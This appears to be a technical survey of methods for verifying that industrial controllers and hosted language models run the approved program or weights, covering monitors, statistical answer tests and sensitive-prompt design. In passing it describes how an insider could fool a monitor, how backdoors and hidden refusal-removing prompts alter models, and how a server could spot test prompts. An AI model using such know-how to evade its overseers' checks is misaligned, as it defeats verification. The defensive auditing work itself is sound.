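An alteration that acts on one input in 1,000 is kept 99% of the time, compared with 39% for one that acts on one in 10,000 and 0.5% for one in a million. A saboteur who wants to avoid discovery would write the last kind, code that does nothing until an unusual combination of readings occurs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that random changes may not resemble an intelligent attacker's work.

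The monitor can catch a hidden change without finding its trigger in advance, because it continuously reads the controller's real inputs. When the trigger occurs, the monitor receives it too, predicts the correct command and raises an alarm as soon as the controller sends a wrong one. An attacker who wants to damage the plant has to make the controller send a wrong command eventually. This approach works well for a water plant, where a valve needs several seconds to close and a tank takes longer to run dry, so an engineer may have time to step in. It would be less reassuring for a machine that a single command can wreck.

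Checking a controller only by its inputs and outputs can miss an alteration until it changes the controller's behaviour. Adding a check of the program won't help if only a change in behaviour triggers that check. *DuAtt* (Athar, Aman and Sikdar, 2025) works this way, watching the physical process continuously with a lightweight mathematical model and inspecting the program only after an anomaly. The random reads in RapidAtt could find dormant code because they don't depend on a change in behaviour.

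The 120 alterations were unlikely to expose another gap, which arises because some of the monitor's inputs are variables that the control program itself writes. For example, when the first controller receives a shutdown request, its program sets a state variable to 3. Suppose an altered program also sets this variable to 3 when nobody has requested a shutdown, but is otherwise unchanged. On the next pass through the loop, the monitor reads a state of 3 and predicts what the original program would do in that state. The altered program does the same thing, so there is no mismatch. This version could also look identical to the original in the selection test, which compared only the commands from the same starting values. A monitor that also predicted the next value of each state variable should catch this alteration.

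### An attacker who knows the monitor

Chen and colleagues assume a strong attacker, an insider who can rewrite the control program, knows every weight in the network, and can alter the sensor readings that the controller and the monitor receive. After changing a command, this attacker adds small errors to the readings so that the network predicts the changed command.

An error in a reading has an effect only if it pushes the value past one of the marks. If the high mark is at 800 millimetres and the water stands at 795, adding 1% takes the reading past the mark, but at 600 it makes no difference. With errors of up to 1%, the attacker could change the network's prediction in 9.4% of cases, but could make it predict one particular wrong command in only 0.18%. With errors of up to 10%, the two figures rose to 61% and 1.6%, though Chen and colleagues expect other defences in the plant to notice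 errors that large.

The 0.18% success rate is an average over 20,000 situations drawn from normal operation, with one command flipped in each, and 36 of the attempts succeeded. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack isn't practical. That holds for an attacker who has to strike at a random moment, but an insider can wait for one of those 36 situations. If the plant regularly passes through one, and the command that can be masked there is harmful, the low average offers little protection. Chen and colleagues suggest running several kinds of model side by side, so that an attacker would have to fool all of them at once.

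An insider with these powers may not need to change the program. If the controller and the monitor receive the same false reading, the original program will send the wrong command and the monitor will predict that command. The comparison checks the program, so a match can show that the plant is safe only if the inputs are genuine.

### What makes the comparison work

An industrial controller always produces the same commands from the same inputs, so a single mismatch is a reason to investigate. One differing answer from a hosted model is much weaker evidence of tampering, because its answers vary even when no one has changed the model.

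A controller is also easier to imitate because it has few possible commands. There were only 12 combinations, and the program was made of simple conditions, so 10,000 random examples were enough for at least 96% accuracy on every controller. A language model has far too many possible answers for a small network to imitate it. Unlike a customer of a closed model, the plant's owner also has the original program to translate.

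Access to the traffic is the hardest condition to carry over. The monitor at the water plant reads every input that reaches the controller, and the argument about hidden triggers depends on this. A customer of a hosted model sees only their own requests. They could run each of their real prompts again on a trusted copy, as Chen and colleagues do, but then they would hardly need the host. Checking a random sample would take less computation, but the monitor would no longer be guaranteed to receive the trigger whenever the server does. Even a customer who checked all their own prompts would learn nothing about the answers other customers get.

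### Watching and asking

This kind of monitor checks how the controller responds to inputs from the plant, without sending any challenges of its own. Because it checks the same commands that run the plant, it avoids the gap between check and use that the timed checksums had, and there is no separate check during which malware could hide. But the verifier can't choose what to test. If the plant hasn't had an emergency this year, the verifier doesn't know whether the controller would still handle one correctly.

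Researchers who try to reconstruct a program from its behaviour face the same choice. *Trace2ST* distinguishes active methods, which query the system, from passive ones, which use only recordings. An active method can directly test an uncertain case, while a passive one can resolve it only if the recording contains that case.

*Cyber-Physical Systems Attestation* (Valente, Barreto and Cardenas, 2014) proposes checking a control system through its physical behaviour over time. As Chen and colleagues describe the proposal, the verifier injects false control signals and compares the system's response with a mathematical model. The verifier can then test rare situations on purpose, but doing so interferes with a working plant, where a false signal could open a real valve. The paper is a position paper meant to start a discussion, so it doesn't settle how often a plant could tolerate such signals.

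Security cameras are a safer place to try the idea. Valente and Cárdenas, in *Using Visual Challenges to Verify the Integrity of Security Cameras*, put a screen in the camera's field of view, showed a new random string on it every few seconds, and checked that the string appeared in the footage. The camera needs no new software. An attacker could defeat a simpler challenge, such as a light that switches on and off, by saving one frame of each state and replaying whichever was needed. With random text, replaying old footage raised the reading error from about 11% to 96%. The paper also tested QR codes, which sometimes failed to decode even without an attack. The verifier therefore tolerated three failures in a row, which gave an attacker about nine seconds to do something unseen.

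The most difficult attack was to cut the current code out of the live picture and paste it onto old footage, so that the challenge got a correct response even though the rest of the picture was false. Valente and Cárdenas proposed using image forensics to detect the pasted area, but admitted that this leads to a contest between forgers and detectors. A test prompt to a hosted model has the same weakness if the server can distinguish it from ordinary requests.

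*PAtt* (Ghaeini, Chan and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to get evidence about a controller's memory from its behaviour. The controller computes a measurement of its program and data, and the result determines the order in which it carries out operations that can be done in any order. The verifier works out that order from the sensor readings. For example, a robot arm can place three parts in six different orders, so a controller with the wrong measurement would pick the right order by luck one time in six. Repeating the test makes such luck less likely. On a real controller driving a robot arm, the system reached 97% accuracy against the attacks its designers tried, which included false sensor readings.

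This is closer to a device checksum than anything Chen and colleagues do, because even a memory change that would otherwise have no visible effect can show up in the arm's movements. But the controller has to run the measuring code, and something must prevent altered software from measuring a clean copy instead. A verifier who can only send prompts can't add such code to a model's server. A prompt goes in through the ordinary input, like the string in front of the camera, and the verifier has to judge the model by its normal responses.

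## Testing whether an endpoint's answers match a reference copy

A hosted model normally samples its answers, so the approved model will sometimes give an answer that looks like it came from a tampered one. If the approved model gives a particular answer with a probability of one in a thousand, a verifier who sends the prompt 10,000 times should expect that answer about ten times. The verifier therefore has to compare how often answers occur, and those frequencies will differ a little by chance even when nobody has changed the model.

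A hypothesis test sets a limit on how much difference the verifier attributes to chance. The null hypothesis is that each answer is as likely to come from the endpoint as from the reference. The verifier chooses a statistic that measures the disagreement between two sets of answers, works out how large it gets when the null hypothesis is true, and raises an alarm only above a limit. The limit determines the false alarm rate, which is how often the test flags an unaltered model. Researchers often set it at 5%. The power of the test is how often it flags a model altered in a given way. Power depends on the alteration, so a test that always catches a swapped model may still miss slight rounding of the weights.

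### A worked example

Suppose the approved model begins its answer to some prompt with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time, and an altered model begins with "Yes" 60% of the time. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.6, the number of answers needed for 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate is about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2=\left(\frac{0.98+0.41}{0.1}\right)^2\approx 194$$

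With 194 answers, the verifier expects 97 to begin with "Yes" and raises an alarm at 83 or fewer, or at 111 or more. The count is roughly normally distributed and these cutoffs are about 1.96 standard deviations from 97, so an unaltered model sets off the alarm about 5% of the time. The altered model averages 116, about 0.84 standard deviations above the upper cutoff, so it sets off the alarm about 80% of the time.

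If the altered model said "Yes" 51% of the time, a test on the same 194 answers would detect the change only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would flag an unaltered model. Reaching 80% power would take about 19,600 answers, because a shift one tenth as large requires roughly a hundred times as many.

The KL divergence expresses the same thing as evidence per answer. For the 60/40 model it is

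$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}\approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Each answer from the altered model adds 0.02 nats on average to the case against it, so 194 answers add 3.9. That corresponds to odds of about 50 to 1, since e^3.9 is about 50. For the 51/49 model the divergence is 0.0002 nats. A rough rule for small shifts follows, which is to divide 4 by the KL divergence to get the number of answers.

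These figures assume that the verifier knows the approved model's probabilities exactly, as they would with a copy of the weights. If the reference is another endpoint, the verifier must estimate the probabilities for both endpoints, and the 60/40 case needs about 390 answers from each. Repeating a test also makes a false alarm more likely. A verifier who tests an endpoint every week at the 5% significance level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the endpoint always serves the approved model.

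### More outcomes than anyone can sample

A real answer can take far more than two forms. Theorists have worked out how many samples are needed to tell whether two distributions over n outcomes are equal, without assuming anything about how they might differ. They usually measure the difference by ε, the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. In the 60/40 case ε is 0.2, and its maximum is 2.

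When the reference is known and all its outcomes are equally likely, the number of samples needed is of the order of √n/ε². Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, settled the case in which the tester has only samples from both sides. The order is then

$$\max\left(\frac{n^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{\sqrt n}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

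and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The table applies both formulas with ε = 0.2. It leaves out the constants, so the numbers give only a sense of scale.

| What the verifier compares | Possible outcomes | Known reference | Both sides sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "No" | 2 | 35 | 35 |
| One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^5 | 7,900 | 18,000 |
| A ten-token answer | 10^50 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^34 |

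The square root comes from the same calculation as the birthday puzzle, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. Suppose an honest endpoint is equally likely to give any of n answers, and an altered one is equally likely to give any of a random half of them. With fewer than roughly √n answers, the verifier will probably see no repeats, and a list without repeats looks the same from either endpoint.

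Language models don't choose evenly among all strings, which helps. Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, showed that the cost of testing against a known reference depends on that particular distribution. *Sampling and the complexity of nature*, a 2020 work that reviews the result, gives the number of samples as about 1/ε² times

$$\left(\sum_i p_i^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

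where the sum leaves out the most likely outcome and the rarest ones. For n equally likely outcomes this comes to about √n, and for a distribution concentrated on a few answers it is much smaller.

That makes tests practical for short answers, but not for long ones. If a model has only two equally likely continuations at each step of a 50-token answer, there are 2^50 possible answers, and the square root of that is about 34 million. Differences between models accumulate over a long answer, so ε may be large, but even with ε = 1 the verifier would need tens of millions of samples for a single prompt.

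Every practical test reduces each answer to a summary and compares the summaries, so it can't detect a change that doesn't alter the summary. One way to avoid this loss is to ask for an answer short enough to compare directly. *AgentProv* (2026) gives the model a task and a short list of tools, and records only which tool it picks. With so few options, enough samples will reveal any difference in the choice of tool, but the test can't detect changes in anything else the model writes.

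### Comparing answers position by position

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the audit of a hosted model as a hypothesis test on samples of text. The test uses a string kernel, a formula for how similar two strings are. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the endpoint and the reference is the average similarity between two reference answers, plus the average similarity between two endpoint answers, minus twice the average similarity between a reference answer and an endpoint answer.

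Suppose the reference answers "red apple" half the time and "green pear" the other half. Two of its answers are equally likely to agree in both positions or in neither, so their average similarity is 1. An endpoint that always answers "red apple" has a similarity of 2 with itself and an average of 1 with the reference, so the distance is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. An endpoint that answers "red pear" or "green apple" with equal probability has an average similarity of 1 both with itself and with the reference, so the distance is 0, even though it never gives the same answer as the reference. With this kernel, the distance depends only on how often each token occurs in each position, and Gao and colleagues prove that different distributions can have all of these frequencies in common.

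They accepted this blind spot because the alternatives need too many samples. A test whose kernel counts only identical answers can in principle detect any difference, but a few hundred long answers may include no two alike. In their experiments, such tests lost power quickly as the answers grew longer, while the position-by-position test lost much less.

The alarm limit was found by drawing two sets of answers from the reference, calculating the distance between them, and repeating this 1,000 times. A verifier who has few reference answers can instead pool them with the endpoint's answers, split the pool at random into two sets of the original sizes, and check how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the original two.

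In the main experiments, the model continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia, each in one of five languages, and gave an average of ten answers per snippet, each up to 50 tokens long. The median power was 77.4% at a 5% false alarm rate, but results varied widely between models. In the table, a watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to its text to recognise it later.

| Model | 4-bit version flagged | 8-bit version flagged | Watermarked version flagged | Unaltered model flagged |
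|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B | 99% | 36% | 47% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% | 75% | 6% |

For Gemma-2 9B, the test flagged the 8-bit version no more often than the original. Its power varied even between two releases of the same small Llama model, at 79% for one and 8% for the other. A verifier therefore can't apply a published power figure to another model, and would have to make altered copies of the approved model and measure how often the test flags them.

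Other alterations were easier to detect. The test had more than 50% power to detect fine-tuning of Llama-3 8B after only 42 small steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 different models, the test distinguished every pair except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine providers in the summer of 2024 and each advertised as one of four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version, since many people regard 16-bit as normal. They flagged eleven. Auditing the most expensive endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. The answers from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were as far from the reference as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's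 model. They were also less varied than the reference answers, which either a lower temperature or different weights could cause. Gao and colleagues had requested temperature 1, but the test can't show whether the provider applied it.

A pass is also weak evidence. Together AI, which had disclosed that it used quantization, passed every test. The test often misses 8-bit versions of small models, so it could easily have passed some quantized endpoints. Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses, and did not share the results with any provider before publication.

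### Ranking one answer among a hundred

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues make more use of the verifier's copy of the weights. For each prompt, they score one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the copy. At each step of an answer, the copy ranks the whole vocabulary by probability, with 1 as the most likely token. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer of four tokens with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (ln 3)/4, or about 0.27. A high score means that the answer contains tokens the approved model ranks as less likely. Only the verifier's copy has to supply probabilities, so the test works on endpoints that return only text.

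The test then locates the endpoint's answer among the other 100. If 62 of them score lower and 4 tie with it, its position is a random number between 0.62 and 0.66. In general, for prompt i,

$$r_i=\frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{\text{reference scores below } s_i\}+U_i\cdot\#\{\text{reference scores equal to } s_i\}\right)$$

where sᵢ is the score of the endpoint's answer, m is 100, and Uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

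If the endpoint serves the approved model, its answer is a 101st draw from the same source, so it's equally likely to land at any place in the order. Over many prompts, the positions should be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, even if typical scores differ from prompt to prompt. If the served model tends to pick tokens to which the approved one assigns low probability, the positions bunch toward 1. Zhu and colleagues measure the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises test, which sorts the positions and adds up the squared distance of each from where it would fall under perfectly even spacing.

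This summary can also miss differences between models, since two models could write different answers with the same spread of scores. Zhu and colleagues tried five ways of scoring answers and chose this one because it best separated altered models from originals.

They compared the test with Gao's, allowing each 100 requests to the endpoint. In their experiments, the provider sent a fraction of requests to an altered model, and they averaged each test's power over all fractions from 0 to 100%. A useless test with a 5% false alarm rate would score 0.05 on this measure.

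| Alteration | Rank test | String-kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit version, three models | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| 8-bit version, three models | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden system prompt that removes refusals, two models | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral scored 0.049 on the rank test, so it flagged them about as often as it would an honest endpoint. The hidden system prompts were easy to detect because they changed the model's answers to everyday questions. The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, and was better than the string-kernel test at telling apart five different models.

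Its other advantage is that it needs only one request per prompt. Zhu and colleagues could therefore use real questions from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, which a provider would find harder to pick out than ten copies of the same Wikipedia snippet. The researchers did not test the method against a provider who knows about it.

The power of a recent test based on likelihoods also depends on what the provider substitutes. In *API-TAIL*, the hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When that release answered one request in ten, the test had 33% power with 200 requests to one provider and 62% with 400. On long answers from the developer's own platform, its power never exceeded 7%.

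### One-word answers

A verifier without the weights can instead reduce the number of possible answers by asking questions with one-word answers. Language models are bad at picking random numbers, and *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses this to identify them. When asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47, Llama 3.3 mostly 53, and GPT-4o mostly 42, 37 or 57.

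The full set has ten such requests, for things like a colour, a city or a coin flip, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. A model's fingerprint consists of the 40 resulting distributions. Bruckner collected fingerprints for 165 models through OpenRouter for $34.44. To compare two distributions P and Q, he averages them to get M and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

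With base-2 logarithms, this measure ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The distance between two fingerprints is the average of this measure over the requests.

To estimate the error rates, he split each model's answers into two halves, using one as the reference and the other as the endpoint under test. The halves came from the same model in 165 trials and from different models in 27,060. Raising the alarm limit lets more substituted models through but flags fewer genuine ones. The equal error rate is the value of both error rates at the limit where they are equal.

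| Requests used, out of 40 | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 7.3% |

With 16 of the requests and 15 answers to each, an audit takes 240 one-word answers and costs a few cents at most. That makes it a good first screen, but any endpoint it flags would need a second test. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, an audit with a 7.3% error rate would flag about 46 of them, along with about 69 that served the right model.

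The fingerprint can also miss small changes. Two halves of the same model's answers to one request typically lie 0.075 apart by chance, while different models lie 0.489 apart. The shift from 50/50 to 60/40 has a divergence of only 0.007, so a fingerprint with this few answers would not detect it on a single request. Because the impostors in the trials were all different models, the 7.3% doesn't measure how well the method detects a quantized copy. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a small Qwen model using short probes, and found that detection depended on both the probe and the model.

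Bruckner's trials also made the task easier because both halves of a genuine pair came from the same endpoint over the same period. For 31 models, he also compared different providers of the same model, in 34 pairs. The median distance rose from 0.140 within one endpoint to 0.227 between providers, compared with 0.463 between different models. Ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Only one exceeded the median for different models, so Bruckner overstates the result when he describes all ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do. That pair was Llama 3.2 3B as served by Cloudflare and by Parasail, at a distance of 0.716. He points out that updated weights, permitted quantization or caching could each produce such a gap.

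### The noise an honest server adds

Some differences between providers arise even when no one has altered the model. Rounding varies with the hardware, serving software and batch size, so the null hypothesis of exact equality is usually false even for an honest endpoint.

An endpoint can answer the same prompt differently because batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The small programs that carry out each operation, called kernels (unrelated to string kernels), use the batch size to choose how to divide the work. If the batch is large, each processor core can take a whole sum. If it's small, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts. The usual explanation is that a graphics processor does many additions at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish, but Thinking Machines found that this doesn't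 happen when a language model answers. The same multiplication on the same data gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row. A server that received exactly the same batch again would return the same answers, but a customer can't control what other customers are asking.

Rounding has the most visible effect at temperature 0, where a tiny change can reverse the order of two almost equally likely tokens. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions at temperature 0 to several providers of two open-weight models and ran the same questions on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly. Log probabilities also changed when the researchers switched the type of graphics processor or the serving software.

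At higher temperatures, random sampling makes such small changes harder to detect, but a large enough sample will still reveal them. Thinking Machines measured the KL divergence between two programs running the same weights, one for training and one for generating text, and found it stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. If a similar gap separated an honest host from the verifier's copy, about 4,000 answers would give the test an 80% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis. More data therefore doesn't always make the verdict more reliable, because with a large enough sample the test mostly detects that the host runs different software.

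Zhu and colleagues ran the same Llama model on two types of graphics processor, the A6000 and the A100, and tested one against the other using only 100 requests. The rank test raised an alarm in 9.4% of trials and the string-kernel test in 14.2%, above the 5% expected if the hardware made no difference. The researchers count an endpoint as deviating only if more than half of the trials raise an alarm, so differences this small don't qualify as deviations. The rank test raised an alarm in 96% of trials for Nebius and 99% for Novita, two commercial hosts of the same model.

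Formatting differences can distort test results more than rounding differences. The string-kernel test flagged Hugging Face's copy of Mistral in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in only 19%. Hugging Face's service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the string-kernel test flagged the copy in 21% of trials. Gao and colleagues also had to match the template that wraps each prompt before the model reads it. The standard template for Llama-3.1 inserted the current date, but the token counts returned by providers showed that they were using a template without it.

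When a test finds a difference, it can be hard to tell which kind it is. Cai and colleagues cite Gao's audit to argue that the string-kernel test can't be fully trusted, because it measured large distances even for a reputable provider, Together AI. But Together's endpoints passed that audit, and the company had disclosed that it used quantization, so a large distance could have reflected a real change.

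A verifier can respond by testing whether the difference is larger than an honest endpoint would produce. Chan and colleagues note that if the test must tolerate a small difference in ε, the number of samples needed rises from the order of n^(2/3) to n/log n. For 100,000 outcomes, that is an increase from about 2,000 to about 9,000, again ignoring constants. The verifier can avoid this increase by summing the squares of the differences, because many tiny discrepancies then count for little. The string-kernel distance sums squared differences in how often each token occurs at each position.

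The verifier also has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Gao and colleagues accepted two versions of the weights. Another way is to run the approved model on several types of hardware and serving software, measure how much the results differ, and set the limit just above that. Kovah and colleagues set their alarm limits in much the same way, from the response times of a clean PC. With such a limit, the test misses any alteration that changes the answers no more than a change of hardware does, which for some models may include 8-bit rounding.

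The string-kernel and rank tests compare distributions, so random sampling always adds noise to their results. *DiFR* (2025) suggests a way to remove this noise with the provider's cooperation. If the provider and the verifier share the seed, the starting number that determines the random draws, the verifier can repeat those draws and check individual tokens, with only rounding noise left. A verifier who can only send prompts has to look for ones on which an alteration changes the probabilities much more than the normal noise of an unaltered model does.

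## Choosing prompts that react to small weight changes

A prompt exposes an altered model much faster when the model's top two answers are almost equally likely, because a small change to the weights may reverse their order. If one answer is far more likely than the rest, it stays the most likely after a small change, and a verifier could repeat the prompt many times without noticing anything.

### Pictures near a tipping point

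The idea of searching for such inputs comes from image recognition. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers a customer who uploads an image classifier (a network that assigns each picture to a class) to a cloud provider. The customer keeps a copy, but can only send pictures to the uploaded network and read the labels. Someone at the provider may have added a backdoor. In the paper's example, a face recognition network identifies anyone who wears a particular pair of glasses as the same man. A customer who doesn't know about the glasses is unlikely to find the backdoor by trying pictures.

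However, adding the backdoor changes the weights, and that also slightly changes the network's scores for pictures without glasses. He and colleagues look for pictures on which this side effect is large. They start from an ordinary picture x and compute the gradient, the list of rates at which the network's outputs f change as each of its weights W changes. They then adjust the pixels step by step to increase

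$$S(x)=\left\|\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\|^2$$

which is the sum of the squares of all these rates. They stop before the picture looks noticeably different from the original.

One picture can't reveal changes to every weight. If a neuron's output is zero for that picture, the network multiplies the weights leading out of the neuron by zero, so small changes to them have no effect. Zecheng He and colleagues therefore pick a set of pictures that together activate as many neurons as possible. In the face recognition network, they tracked 4,096 neurons, and ten pictures activated 3,296 of them.

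The customer raises an alarm if the served model labels any picture differently from the local copy. The table shows how often this happened.

| Alteration | 1 picture | 2 pictures | 5 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recognition network | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Retraining that makes a network misread stop signs | 87.7% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Weights stored with 8 bits instead of 32 | 50.3% | 84.7% | 99.1% |

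Querying with two ordinary pictures detected the stop sign attack only 10.6% of the time. When the provider returned the three most likely labels instead of one, a single optimised picture was enough to detect all three attacks.

He and colleagues report no false alarms, because a classifier always gives the same label to the same picture. However, they ran their experiments on a single machine. A picture close enough to a boundary to react to 8-bit rounding might also change its label when an honest provider moves the network to different hardware. The problem is worse with a language model, since random sampling alone will produce different answers.

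### What makes a prompt sensitive

For a language model, the useful measure is how much evidence each answer provides, which is the KL divergence between the approved and altered models' answer probabilities. Suppose an alteration Δ, the list of changes to all the weights, multiplies the probability p(y) of each token y by 1 + r(y). The probabilities still have to add up to 1, so the average of r, weighted by p, is zero. For small r, ln(1 + r) is about r − r²/2, which gives

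$$\mathrm{KL}=-\sum_y p(y)\ln(1+r(y))\approx\tfrac12\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)^2$$

Going from 50/50 to 60/40 makes r equal to +0.2 and −0.2, so the formula gives 0.02 nats, the same as the exact calculation for that example.

Each r(y) is in turn about g(y)ᵀΔ, where g(y) is the gradient of ln p(y). This expression multiplies each weight's change by its effect on ln p(y) and adds up the results. Substituting it gives

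$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{T}F\Delta,\qquad F=\sum_y p(y)\,g(y)\,g(y)^{T}$$

The table of numbers F is called the Fisher information, and every prompt has its own. The evidence per answer is approximately proportional to the square of the size of the weight change, so halving a change leaves about a quarter as much evidence. This approximation holds only for small changes.

When there are only two possible tokens, the divergence at temperature 1 is about ½p(1 − p)δ², where p is the probability of one token and δ is how much the alteration changes the gap between their scores. A prompt is therefore more sensitive when the two tokens are about equally likely, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a 50/50 split but only 0.01 for 99/1. The score gap should also depend strongly on the weights. If an alteration shifts the gap by 0.1 on an ordinary prompt with a 50/50 split, the divergence is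 0.00125 nats, and the rough rule of dividing 4 by the divergence gives 3,200 answers. If the same alteration shifts the gap by 1 on another prompt with a 50/50 split, about 32 answers are enough.

The verifier doesn't know Δ, so designers have to replace ΔᵀFΔ with something they can calculate. A common choice is the trace of F, the sum of its diagonal entries. If Δ has length ρ and points in a random direction among d weights, the average of ΔᵀFΔ equals ρ² times the trace, divided by d. The trace is therefore a good guide to the effect of alterations unrelated to the prompt.

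### Permitted tokens

*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts sensitive inputs to language models. The model's owner uses full access to the weights to make the prompts. A trusted third party then stores them and gives them to users who want to check a cloud host.

Computing the gradient for billions of weights at every step of a search is slow, so Bai and colleagues instead search for prompts that make the model's output sensitive to the weights of its last layer. This layer multiplies a list of internal values, h, by a table of weights to get the score of each token. If h contains the value 3, adding 0.01 to the weight that multiplies it raises that token's score by 0.03. Larger values in h therefore make the scores more sensitive to these weights, so the search only has to maximize the overall size of h (its norm). For Llama-3 8B, this cut the time to make one prompt from 17 minutes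 to 5. Bai and colleagues also argue that, under certain assumptions, sensitivity to one layer's weights rises and falls with sensitivity to the others', and they observed this in a small Qwen model.

The shortcut measures changes in the scores, which don't always change the answer. If one token leads by 10 points, p(1 − p) is about 0.00005, and shifting its lead by half a point makes almost no difference to what the model writes. The argument that large score changes lead to large probability changes relies on a constant that shrinks toward zero as the lead grows, so the experiments support the method better than the theory does.

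To allow for random sampling, the owner records the 50 tokens that the approved model is most likely to produce first for each prompt. A user sends the prompt once and raises an alarm if the answer starts with any other token. If the host samples only from the 50 most likely tokens, as is common, a false alarm can occur only if rounding changes which tokens those are.

When a user sends several prompts, one forbidden token is enough to raise an alarm. Bai and colleagues choose prompts whose internal values h lie far apart, so the prompts are less likely to all miss the same alteration. For a backdoor in the last three layers of a small Qwen model, two prompts chosen this way detected 88.2% of cases, compared with 61.6% for two chosen at random from the same pool.

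Across five models and eight kinds of alteration, a single prompt detected between 43.4% and 100% of cases, and five prompts detected at least 99.2%. The alterations included 8-bit and 4-bit rounding and fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, with and without a backdoor. The string-kernel and rank tests often missed 8-bit versions even with 100 or more answers.

One result on false alarms looks wrong. When the host sampled from the 100 most likely tokens instead of 50, the unaltered model set off an alarm in 11.2% of tests with one prompt but only 2.8% with five. If a single forbidden token is enough to set off an alarm, adding prompts can't make false alarms rarer, and the rate for five independent prompts would be about 45%. A verifier should measure the false-alarm rate on the approved model before relying on the published figure.

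### Telling tampering from a temperature change

A list of permitted tokens ignores how often each token appears. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares these frequencies too, using up to 100 answers to each prompt. It also aims to avoid raising an alarm when the host has changed only the temperature.

Lowering the temperature raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the approved model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Halving the temperature squares these numbers, and after rescaling they become 78%, 20% and 2%. A host whose answers follow that pattern may be serving the approved model at half the temperature. A split of 60%, 10% and 30% doesn't match any temperature, because the second and third tokens have switched order.

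After 30 answers, the test starts fitting β to the counts, and it raises an alarm if even the best fit is poor. It also raises an alarm if a token the owner hasn't recorded appears too early. For example, if the approved model produces an unrecorded token once in 1,000 answers, the chance of seeing one in the first 11 answers is only about 1%.

A frequency check that allows for temperature can miss some changes to the model. If a prompt has only two possible tokens, lowering the temperature could produce any shift toward the more likely one. A model altered so that a 60/40 split becomes 70/30 would therefore pass the check on that prompt, however many answers the verifier collected.

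To find prompts, Hu and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how spread out the answer probabilities are:

$$H=-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$$

The search looks for prompts that maximise the length of the entropy's gradient minus a multiple of the entropy. A long gradient means that small weight changes strongly affect how spread out the answers are, and it also sets a lower bound on the trace of F. Low entropy makes the approved model's answers predictable, so an unusual answer stands out. The search first adjusts the continuous numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, then replaces them with real tokens. This takes about eight hours for 100 prompts on a 7-billion-parameter model. In experiments, removing the entropy term reduced the detection rate for one poisoned model from 89% to 64%.

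Yet this measure misses some of the most sensitive prompts. When two tokens' scores differ by z, the size of the entropy's gradient is proportional to p(1 − p)|z|. At an exact tie, z is zero, so the measure is zero even though p(1 − p) is at its maximum. The measure peaks at a split of about 82/18, and the penalty on entropy pushes the search toward even more lopsided splits.

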